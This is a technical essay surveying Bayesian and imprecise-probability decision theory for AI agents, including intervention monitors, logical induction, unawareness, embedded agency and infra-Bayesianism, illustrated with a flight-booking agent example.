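- It treats utilities and costs as uncertain and learns them from feedback.
- It improves decisions without adding much delay or memory use.
- It condenses the history into a belief state of limited size.
- It accepts human feedback and messages from other agents as evidence.
- It fits the typed interfaces that programmers already use for agents.
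- It works with images, audio and video as well as text.
- People can use it without knowing Bayesian statistics, through simple controls such as a confidence threshold or a cost scale.

Most of these are requirements on software. The requirement to learn utilities adds the most to the flight example, where the utilities of 20 and −100 were given. A real agent may be more uncertain about how much a wrong ticket would upset its user than about which date the user meant.

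The proposal's weak point is the observation model pᵢ. Messages are long, varied and sometimes written to persuade, and a model of them fitted on last month's tasks may be wrong this month. If it is wrong, or if the controller treats related messages as independent, even careful updating leads to confident mistakes. Papamarkou and colleagues admit both problems and suggest recalibrating against known outcomes, using smaller exponents, and handing over to a human when confidence rests on weak evidence. These remedies make the controller more cautious, but they don't identify the correct model.

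Nobody has shown that the design works in practice, either. Lin and colleagues report that no agent system in their collection of 120 papers implements it, but their survey appeared only three months after the proposal, so this is weak evidence about whether the design would succeed. Papamarkou and colleagues call their examples starting points, and concede that there is little evidence that agents run by ordinary prompts do worse without explicit probabilities. They expect the need for explicit probabilities to become apparent on longer tasks with higher stakes.

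### Risk of failure and the gain from intervening

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the risk of failure does not settle whether to interrupt an agent. The decision depends on the *intervention advantage*, which Lin and colleagues write as

Aᵢ(hₜ) = E[U | do(i), hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ].

U is the utility of the run, hₜ is the history so far, and i is an intervention such as asking the user, handing over to a person or stopping. Their example is an agent that may open the wrong file or send an email to the wrong person. The two mistakes can be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo, because the agent can close the file.

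The flight example shows how much this matters. In each row below, the date has a 30% chance of being wrong. A correct booking has a utility of 20, and asking a reliable user subtracts 2. A wrong ticket subtracts 5 if the agent can cancel it and 100 if it can't.

| Situation | Continue | Ask | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to buy a ticket that it can cancel | 12.5 | 18 | 5.5 |
| About to buy a non-refundable ticket | −16 | 18 | 34 |
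| Has already bought the non-refundable ticket | −16 | −18 | −2 |

A monitor that asks whenever the risk exceeds a threshold must treat all three cases alike. If a question cost 10 instead of 2, asking would be worthwhile only before the non-refundable purchase. Because the purchase can't be undone, a question is very valuable before it and useless afterward, so a warning must be early as well as accurate. A simpler safeguard is to deny the agent whole classes of irreversible actions in advance, which can limit the damage even when its confidence is wrong.

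Lin and colleagues take the idea from *Calibration Is Not Control*, in which Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the utility lost by using a risk threshold. The paper's main test used agents built on two small open models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks. The researchers replayed runs up to a chosen point and then tried each option from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert, or quitting. This showed which option was best at each point and a given rule's *regret*, the utility it lost compared with the best option.

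Zhang and colleagues tested a score that predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06, but using it to trigger handovers gave a regret of 0.51. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. They then trained the same type of model on the same inputs to predict the utility of handing over instead of the chance of failure, and regret fell to 0.09.

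Recalibrating the agents' confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged. This kind of recalibration changes the scores without changing the order of the cases, so a threshold can pick out exactly the same groups of cases as before.

These figures assume an expert that knows how to finish the task, so they overstate the benefit of handing over. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over, the controller trained on the results of interventions handed over in 35% of runs, and 45% succeeded. The controller that reacted to the risk of failure handed over in 48%, and 37% succeeded. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions.

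An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, these interventions lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% even in the best case.

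Suppose a share p of runs would fail without intervention, and that intervening rescues a share r of those but spoils a share d of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interventions could help only if more than 82% of runs would fail without them. About 89% did, and in the full test the best significant improvement was 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how badly agents handle correction in the middle of a run, which better prediction of failure would not fix.

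None of this counts against Bayesian decision theory, which has always required an agent to compare the expected utilities of its options. Thresholding the risk is a shortcut that is correct when stopping is the only alternative to carrying on and always has the same utility, as in the exam rule for answering or declining a question. Papamarkou and colleagues would offer users two simple controls, a confidence threshold and a cost scale, and the cost scale is therefore the safer one.

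### Doing without explicit beliefs

The controller that did well in Zhang and colleagues' tests is a set of decision trees trained on the results of past interventions. It has no belief state and never applies Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learning similarly often trains an agent to choose actions that earn high rewards without assigning explicit probabilities to hidden facts. Other methods choose the action with the best worst-case outcome, or try options whose value is still uncertain.

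Some of these methods match or approximate the Bayesian ideal without using explicit beliefs. To act optimally in the tiger problem, an agent only needs to count how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to extract such counting rules automatically from the solution of a POMDP, so that the agent can act optimally without continuing to track probabilities. Papamarkou and colleagues cite studies in which networks with memory, trained on many related tasks, came to behave approximately like ideal Bayesian predictors.

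The main advantage of explicit beliefs is that they remain useful when the task changes. When listening became less reliable, the margin needed before opening a door rose from two to five, so an agent that had only learned to wait for a margin of two would have opened the door too early. An agent with a belief state can recalculate with the new reliability or the new penalty for a mistake. This is a considerable advantage for an agent whose tools and users keep changing, if the calculation is feasible.

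### The cost of an exact solution

A complete plan specifies a first action and what to do after every possible observation. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. An agent with 10 actions and 100 possible observations after each has 10¹⁰¹ plans for two steps. In the tiger problem, most plans are not the best under any belief the agent could hold, and only 5 of the 27 two-step plans are worth keeping. Kaelbling and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids listing every plan, but it can still take exponentially long on some problems.

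Papamarkou and colleagues therefore suggest approximating the value of information, either by looking one step ahead or by training a model to estimate it. But an agent that looks only one step ahead can miss the value of combining checks. Suppose the two Fridays are equally likely and the agent can check the user's calendar and old emails, where each check lowers its payoff by 2. Either source gives the right date 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. One source alone can raise the probability of a date only to 0.8, below the 0.83 that a booking requires, so an agent that looks one step ahead finds no value in either check and declines to book. If it instead checks both and books only when they agree, its expected payoff is 0.64 × 20 − 0.04 × 100 − 4 = 4.8.

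Looking two steps ahead solves this problem, but others would need three or ten steps, and each extra step makes the calculation much longer. An exact solution assumes that the agent finishes this calculation before it acts.

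## Unfinished reasoning and possibilities nobody listed

Sequential Bayesian decision theory describes an agent that has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows and has listed every possibility. Real agents run out of time to think and encounter events they had not considered. More data about tools and users would not remove either problem.

### Probabilities for facts one could work out

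The number 8,633 is 89 × 97, but few people could tell at a glance that it isn't prime. About 11% of numbers of that size are prime, so 11% is a sensible first estimate of the probability that it is. Checking that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it raises the probability to about 41%, and finding that 89 does lowers it to zero. These changes come from more arithmetic, not from new observations of the world. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

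The axioms of probability rule out both guesses. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Arithmetic alone implies that 8,633 is not prime, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that 8,633 is not prime, even if they have never looked for its factors.

The same applies to computer programs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for not knowing what a program will output. We may not know its input, which is an ordinary lack of information, or we may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result. In the second case, the probability axioms allow only 0 or 1 as the probability that the program halts with an error, although finding out which could take a week of computing. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method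 can determine whether a program ever halts.

Ordinary probability can get around this by leaving out some of what the agent knows. The controller that Papamarkou and colleagues proposed started with a probability of 0.5 that a piece of code would pass its tests, although the code and the tests usually settle whether it will. The controller's model ignores the code's text and treats the code as a random draw from similar pieces. That works for combining reports from checkers, but it doesn't determine how the probability should change as an agent reads the code line by line.

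According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule. If A implies B, the reasoner must consider B at least as probable as A only after proving the implication. This rule permits a probability of 41% that 8,633 is prime, but it also permits 3% or 97%. Savage wrote about the problem in the same year. He wanted such probabilities to match how often similar claims are true, so that a distant digit of π would have a 10% probability of being 7. He also wanted a theory that took the effort of thinking into account.

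The standard defence of the axioms is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this sets an impossible standard, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't to guarantee a profit. For example, a bookmaker who has factored 8,633 can charge someone 41 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime, knowing that it isn't. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker standard that a limited reasoner could meet.

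### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues supply such a standard by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 41 cents means a probability of 0.41. Each day, a slow deductive process proves more theorems and the market sets new prices. Traders see all the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to compute an order grows at most polynomially with the number of days.

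A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses come from valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the market sells "8,633 is prime" at 30 cents and "8,633 is not prime" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and the pair is certain to be worth $1. The trader makes 20 cents without needing an opinion on whether 8,633 is prime. A market that kept mispricing pairs like this forever would let the trader earn unlimited money at no risk, so it would not be a logical inductor.

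A computer program can provably set prices that meet the standard. Part of the program sets prices to limit what a single trader can gain. The trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so if the trader would buy a share at one price and sell it at another, it does neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem extends this result to many sentences at once. The program searches for prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so no more than $1 over all time.

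Another part of the program combines all the efficient traders into one. It adds them to the mixture in order, one per day, limits how much each can lose, and gives later traders less weight. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the mixture could too. But the program sets prices so that the mixture can never gain more than $1, which means no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Many guarantees follow from this one standard:

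- The price of every sentence settles down, and the final prices satisfy all the axioms of probability.
- If a fast method writes out a series of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, even if its proof is far too long to have appeared by then.
- If a share p of the statements in a series are true and no efficient method can find a pattern in which ones, their prices approach p. For distant digits of π, this gives the 10% that Savage wanted.
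- If a fast method writes out programs that all halt, the market comes to expect each one to halt, often long before anyone could finish running it. If the programs never halt, the market comes to expect them not to halt within any computable time limit, even if nobody can prove that they run forever.
- Today's price approaches the market's own estimate of its later price. This is a logical counterpart of the martingale property that Falck and colleagues tested in language models.

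### What the market cannot promise

These guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at ten cents for the first million days, because the guarantees allow any finite number of mistakes. No program can calculate, in general, how long one must wait for a good price. If one could, it could also determine whether any statement is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, which no program can do. The algorithm also finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal".

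Good prices can also look badly calibrated. The researchers describe statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π decides whether all the statements in a group are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but if the latest group has a billion statements and they turn out true, most statements priced at 50 cents so far will have been true. The statements in a group share a cause, like the two steps that depended on one coin.

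For an agent, the most important omission may be that logical induction has no method for choosing what to think about. An agent deciding whether to keep checking a program for another minute needs to know whether the extra minute is worthwhile. Savage raised this problem of accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes.

Logical induction therefore keeps the probabilities of Bayesian theory but drops the requirement that they satisfy the axioms at every moment. Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as an ideal to compare practical methods with. It shows that one can reason coherently about unfinished calculations, but it doesn't give a usable probability for a particular program in a practical amount of time.

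Garrabrant and colleagues list the handling of *old evidence* as a desirable property, but consider it unclear how well their method does this. When scientists think of a new theory that explains a long-known anomaly, they count the anomaly in its favour. A perfect Bayesian could never do this, because it has weighed every hypothesis against every fact from the start. The problem of old evidence arises because people have trouble thinking of the right hypotheses.

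### Small worlds that grow

In Savage's small worlds, the decision-maker can draw up a complete table of states, acts and consequences before choosing. Steele and Stefánsson write in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the best anyone can do is list the contingencies in at least as much detail as their purposes require. But a decision-maker may not know which details their purposes require.

*Unawareness* means not having thought of a possibility, which is different from considering it improbable. If the flight agent gives an expired passport a probability of 0.001, Bayes' rule can raise that figure in light of evidence, but it can't add an entry for passports if the agent's table has none.

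Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) gives a theory of how the table should grow. They build the states from acts and consequences, so that each state specifies what every act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences each give 2² = 4 states. If the decision-maker discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. If they discover a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits into two.

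People can also learn that an act may have a consequence they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever but did not know that mosquitoes carried it, or that the bowls were breeding mosquitoes.

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how someone ranks two acts that differ only in the old states. They prove from this and the usual axioms of expected utility that the ratios between the old states' probabilities stay the same, so each old state loses the same fraction of its probability to the new ones. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because ruling the new states out again by Bayes' rule would restore the old probabilities.

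Suppose the flight agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the 12th and 0.1 to the 19th. As before, a good ticket has a utility of 20, a useless ticket has a utility of −100, and not booking has a utility of 0. The agent then realises that the passport may have expired, which would make any ticket useless.

| | Before | Passport expired: 5% | Passport expired: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| User can fly and means the 12th | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.81 |
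| User can fly and means the 19th | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| Passport has expired | Not listed | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility of booking the 12th | 8 | 2.6 | −2.8 |

The probabilities of the two dates stay in a ratio of 9 to 1 in every column, but the best decision changes. Booking without asking the user is worthwhile only if the probability of an expired passport is below about 7.4%, and reverse Bayesianism does not determine that probability. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but a Bayesian has to choose a prior only once, while an agent in a growing world has to choose another probability after each discovery.

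### When a discovery changes the old ratios

Keeping the ratios fixed can also be wrong. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that becoming aware of a possibility often provides information in itself. If the agent thinks of passports only because the airline's website warns that many travellers to Lisbon have been turned away, it has learned a fact as well as a possibility. The paper proposes a broader rule, in which the agent extends its old probabilities to a larger set of states and then updates on what it has learned. The old ratios are certain to stay the same only if the new information rules out none of those states.

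A new possibility can also change the meaning of evidence the agent already has. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on the two Fridays, then finds a dinner in Lisbon on the 12th in the user's calendar. It puts the chance of such an entry at 90% if the user is flying on the 12th and 10% if the user is flying on the 19th, so it raises its probability for the 12th to 90%.

Then the agent realises that the user may share the calendar with a colleague. It gives this a probability of 50% before taking the entry into account. If the calendar is shared, it considers the entry 50% likely whichever day the user flies. The entry now has a probability of 70% if the user means the 12th and 30% if they mean the 19th, so the agent should lower its probability for the 12th to 70%. The ratio between the dates falls from 9:1 to 7:3, although the agent has neither found new evidence nor thought of another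 date.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can apply the rule at an earlier point. The odds were even before the agent saw the calendar, and they stay even when it adds the possibility of a shared calendar. Updating again on the dinner then gives 0.7. This answers the objection only if the agent has kept its original evidence. If its memory contains just "the 12th, 90% sure", it cannot work out how much of that confidence came from the calendar. It would have to record the reasons for its beliefs as well as their strength.

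### A catch-all for everything else

A simpler fix is to add a "something else" entry to the table from the start. The agent might give the two known dates a total probability of 0.95 and keep 0.05 for everything it hasn't thought of. It is then never certain its list is complete, and it can become more cautious when events don't fit the list.

But to update this probability, the agent needs to know how likely an observation is under "something else". Suppose the airline returns an unfamiliar error that would happen 1% of the time under the known possibilities. If the agent assumes the error would happen 50% of the time under "something else", the probability of "something else" rises from 0.05 to 0.72. If it assumes 2%, the probability rises only to 0.10. The agent has little basis for choosing between 50% and 2%, because it can't derive a particular prediction from a possibility that hasn't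 been described.

It also needs a utility for an outcome that it can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their earlier theory to include both. Their decision-makers have beliefs about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence, and they assign a utility to consequences that they can't imagine and that may not exist. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) covers a related case, in which someone samples objects one after another and may find a kind they have never seen. These papers show that expected utility theory can include a catch-all, but the decision-maker still has to supply the probabilities and utilities.

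Experience can provide some of them. *Beyond Uncertainty* tries to explain how people seem to learn in which situations to expect surprises, even though they cannot control what they are unaware of. An agent could learn this too, by recording how often unlisted problems occur in each kind of task. Suppose that such problems ruined 2 of its last 400 domestic bookings (0.5%) and 30 of its last 300 long-haul ones (10%). If an unlisted problem does as much harm as an expired passport, the agent in the table should book domestic flights without checking, but stop and check before booking long-haul ones.

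This makes the catch-all useful for deciding when to be careful, but not what to check. It works only if surprises stay about as frequent as they were in the past, and rare disasters would be missing from the record.

### An agent inside the world it models

Unfinished reasoning and incomplete lists both arise because the agent is smaller than the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but for any game, he knows what each button would do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store even one fully accurate description of it.

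Alexei has neither problem, because he has worked out every consequence and his list of games is complete. Emmy's brain or computer is only a small part of what she is reasoning about, so she runs out of both time and space. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the true world is not among her hypotheses and that she has to revise her beliefs in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. They point out that both facts invalidate theoretical guarantees.

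The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all of these environments. But no computer could run AIXI, so a world containing AIXI is not one of the environments it considers.

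An agent that is part of the world it reasons about also has a harder time comparing actions. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own program well enough to be certain it will take the $5. Its expected utility given that it takes the $10 is then undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. The do-operator avoids the division by treating the action as if something outside the agent had set it. But if the agent is a fixed program that outputs 5, the statement "this program outputs 10" is a logical contradiction, and most theories of "what if" questions don't cover contradictions.

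Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that makes this mistake. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5. The proof shows that if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing, which is true only because the program never takes the $10.

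An agent that is unsure what it will do next avoids the division by zero, so the problem is less pressing for a booking agent than the expired passport. Researchers are still working out how far such failures extend. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent in the ways people commonly claim, focusing on a version that predicts its own actions together with its observations.

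An agent can decide well without modelling the whole world. To book a flight, it needs a good model of dates, fares and passports, but not of the ocean below. But a model that leaves out something relevant can do damage. Suppose an airline's service fails 30% of the time, but the agent has listed only two possible failure rates, 10% and 50%, and considers them equally likely. After 100 calls with 30 failures, Bayes' rule gives odds of more than 1,200 to 1 in favour of 50%. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but it is now almost certain of a false failure rate. More data would make it even more certain, which is one reason some theories use a set of probability distributions instead of one.

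## Sets of probabilities in place of a single one

Bayesian theory requires an agent to have an exact probability for everything it considers, even when its evidence supports only a rough range. In theories of *imprecise probability*, the agent can instead hold a set of probability distributions.

### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where one cannot. A roulette player faces risk, while a firm launching a product unlike any before it faces what economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*.

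Savage's theory treats the two alike. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged it with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Asked to choose between winning $1 if a randomly drawn marble is red and winning $1 if it is blue, many people choose red. Asked to choose between $1 for "red or yellow" and $1 for "blue or yellow", many of them choose "blue or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the colours, the first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no single probability distribution fits both choices.

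The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Ellsberg's pattern of choices as robust, although some experiments find it less often than expected. It also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, so someone with exact probabilities could make the same choices out of suspicion.

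For an agent, the amount of evidence behind a number matters more than the psychology. The flight agent might give the 12th a probability of 0.7 because 700 of its last 1,000 users meant the nearer Friday, or because it has no data and 0.7 seemed reasonable. A Bayesian can represent the difference, since a few more users would change the second figure much more. But if the agent must book now, both cases give the same expected utility and so the same decision. Advocates of imprecise probability think the decisions could reasonably differ.

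### Credal sets and the worst case

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. For a credal set C and a payoff f, the *lower expectation* is the smallest expected payoff that any member gives:

E̲(f) = min over p in C of E_p[f].

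The *upper expectation* is the largest. If f pays 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities. The credal set for the urn contains every distribution with r = 1/3 and b + y = 2/3:

| Winning colours | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

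Picking the bet whose lowest probability of winning is higher reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. The set also contains more information than a separate range for each colour. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but only the set shows that they always add up to 2/3.

*Maxmin expected utility* is the rule of choosing the action with the highest lower expectation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with deriving it in 1989 from axioms about preferences. One of these axioms favours hedging. For example, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees a one-in-three chance of winning.

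Suppose the flight agent knows only that the probability p of the 12th lies between 0.5 and 0.9. With the earlier utilities for a non-refundable ticket (20 if correct, −100 if wrong), booking the 12th is worth 120p − 100, which ranges from −40 to 8. Declining is worth 0, so the worst-case rule rejects booking. Asking a reliable user is worth 18 whatever p is, so the agent asks. An agent with any single probability in the range would also ask. The set matters when the user can't be reached, because a Bayesian with p = 0.9 would then book, while the worst-case rule declines.

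### Evidence that widens the set

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every member. This can make the agent's opinion less definite no matter what it learns, an effect philosophers call *dilation*.

Suppose the flight agent considers the two Fridays equally likely and can cancel the ticket, so a wrong booking loses only 5. Booking either date then has an expected value of 7.5. Another agent now reports that the user means the 12th. The flight agent has no idea how likely this report is to be right, so its probability for the 12th goes from exactly 0.5 to anything between 0 and 1. The worst-case expected value for either date is now −5, so the agent declines to book unless it picks the date by tossing a coin. A report of the 19th would have had the same effect.

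The philosopher Roger White constructed a coin puzzle with this structure and objected that anyone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. According to a reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each distribution in the set obeys that principle, because its present 0.5 is the average of the probabilities it would assign after the two possible reports. The two reports also lead to different sets, even though the range for the 12th is the same. After one report, the 12th is likely if the sender is reliable, and after the other, it is unlikely if the sender is reliable.

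This makes dilation coherent, but the agent still loses a good booking by reading a message. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, free information has positive expected value for a Bayesian, and dilation undermines that result. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether changing the update rule or excluding the sets that dilate would help. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* finds similar losses of opinion in a broader class of theories, so credal sets are not the only cause.

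Knowing something about the sender's reliability helps a great deal. If the flight agent knows that the sender is right at least 70% of the time, a report of the 12th raises the probability of that date from 0.5 to between 0.7 and 1. Booking is then worth at least 12.5.

Very wide sets can also prevent learning. If the probability of a hypothesis starts anywhere from 0 to 1, it stays anywhere from 0 to 1 after any evidence that does not settle the matter, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1. Walley accepted this as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower sets allow learning. For example, if the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, three independent pieces of evidence, each nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, raise the lower end to 0.88.

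### Plans reversed midway

Worst-case choice can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan without any surprise having occurred. This is *dynamic inconsistency*.

In the non-refundable ticket example, p is between 0.5 and 0.9. If the user answers correctly 90% of the time and asking costs 2, booking whichever date the user names is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 6, whatever p is. Booking only when the user says "the 12th" is worth 28p − 12, which is as low as 2 when p is 0.5. Under the worst-case rule, the agent therefore books whichever date the user names.

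Now the user says "the 19th". Updating every member of the set gives the 19th a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. In the worst case, booking that date is worth −40, so the agent declines. It has switched to the plan that guarantees only 2, although it knew from the start that the user might give this answer.

An agent that foresees the switch may avoid asking. If the question cost 5, keeping to the original plan would guarantee 3, but the plan the agent would actually carry out could be worth −1, so by its own rule it would do better to decline the task.

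One remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and follow it. This works if the plan covers every possible observation, but the number of complete plans grows very rapidly with the length of a run.

In 2010, Adam Elga used a sequence of two bets to argue that rational agents need exact probabilities. The first bet loses $10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. The second, on the same toss, wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. An agent that judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

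An agent can follow the worst-case rule and avoid this mistake by considering its total position. After accepting the first bet, it could lose $10, but adding the second guarantees a gain of $5, so it accepts both. Some philosophers defend less strict rules that permit refusing both bets but don't require it. The example is a good reason for an agent on a long task to apply the rule to the whole run rather than to each step separately.

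### The price of caution

A worst-case decision can depend on a single extreme member of the set. If the 12th has a probability between 0.80 and 0.95, a non-refundable booking could be worth as little as −4, so the agent declines. If the lower end is 0.84 instead, the booking is worth at least 0.8, so the agent books. The upper end makes no difference in either case. Someone still has to choose the set's limits, and that choice can be as debatable as choosing a single probability.

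*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent gives up by being cautious in a game with two slot machines. One machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also occasionally took away 1,000 points. The worst-case agent learned which machine paid more, but did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

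When 99% of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent had a median *regret* of 9.6, where regret is how many fewer points an agent earned than the best strategy for someone who knew the true world. A Bayesian agent that correctly expected 99% risky worlds did equally well, while one that expected only 1% had a median regret of 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that correctly expected 1%.

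The worst-case rule therefore protected the agent from its prior, but only because that prior was very bad. The reported figures imply that, compared with playing the other machine, playing the trapped machine loses 9.6 points on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which machine was which would avoid the trap if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%.

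Long runs make excessive caution more likely. When the dependence between steps is unknown, a run of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, can have any chance of success from 0 to 0.99. An agent that applied the worst-case rule to this whole range would never start a task with anything to lose. The agent needs some evidence about the dependence before the rule becomes useful.

*Interval dominance* is a less cautious rule that excludes an action only if its upper expectation is below another action's lower expectation. In the flight example, it excludes both booking and declining when a reliable user can answer, because each is worth less than 18. If nobody can answer, it permits both and leaves the choice open. Critics call this paralysis, while defenders reply that the evidence favours neither action.

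### Recording trust in a source

Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, assign probability to sets of possibilities without dividing it among their members. Suppose a colleague says "the 12th" and the agent considers the report trustworthy with probability 0.6. The agent assigns 0.6 to the 12th and the remaining 0.4 to "either date". Its *belief* in the 12th is 0.6, and the *plausibility* of the 12th is 1 because it also includes the undivided 0.4. This corresponds to a credal set in which the probability of the 12th ranges from 0.6 to 1.

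Dempster's rule combines independent reports. A second, equally trusted report of the 12th raises the belief to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A second source that only repeats the first should not raise the belief, as with the code checker that ran twice.

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed *subjective logic*, which records an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1, together with a base rate for turning the opinion into a single probability. For the report above, the first three values are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability of the 12th is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If another agent receives this opinion and trusts the sender only half as much as its own judgement, it can halve the belief to 0.3 and raise the uncertainty to 0.7. A probability of 80% alone would not show how much of the figure came from evidence and how much from the base rate.

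### When every exact hypothesis is false

Bayesian learning guarantees usually assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses (*realizability*), which an embedded agent like Emmy cannot rely on. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, replaces complete descriptions of the world with partial ones. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits open.

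For the airline's unreliable service, a partial hypothesis could be that every call has a 20% to 40% chance of failing. This is true if the rate is always 30%, and also if it varies within that range over time or with the agent's earlier calls. Formally, a hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over observations, and a different distribution from the set may apply each time. The agent can still give prior probabilities to several such hypotheses and average over them, using the worst case only for what each hypothesis does not specify.

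The theory also changes the update, to prevent the reversal in the booking example. Its basic object is an *affine measure*, (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of value. It values a payoff f at

λ E_μ[f] + b.

An *infradistribution* is a set of these objects, and the agent uses the lowest value that any of them gives. At the start, λ = 1 and b = 0, so the set works like a credal set. After an observation, the agent keeps only the histories that match it, and λ falls to the probability of that observation. The agent also adds to b what its plan would have earned in the histories it has just ruled out.

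When the user says "the 19th", the agent rules out the answer "the 12th", which would have led it to book the 12th. The table shows the two extreme members of the set and leaves out the 2 that the agent has already spent on asking.

| Initial probability of the 12th | λ | b | Book the 19th | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 + 0.50 × 8 = 8 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 15.2 | 15.2 − 0.18 × 40 = 8 | 15.2 |

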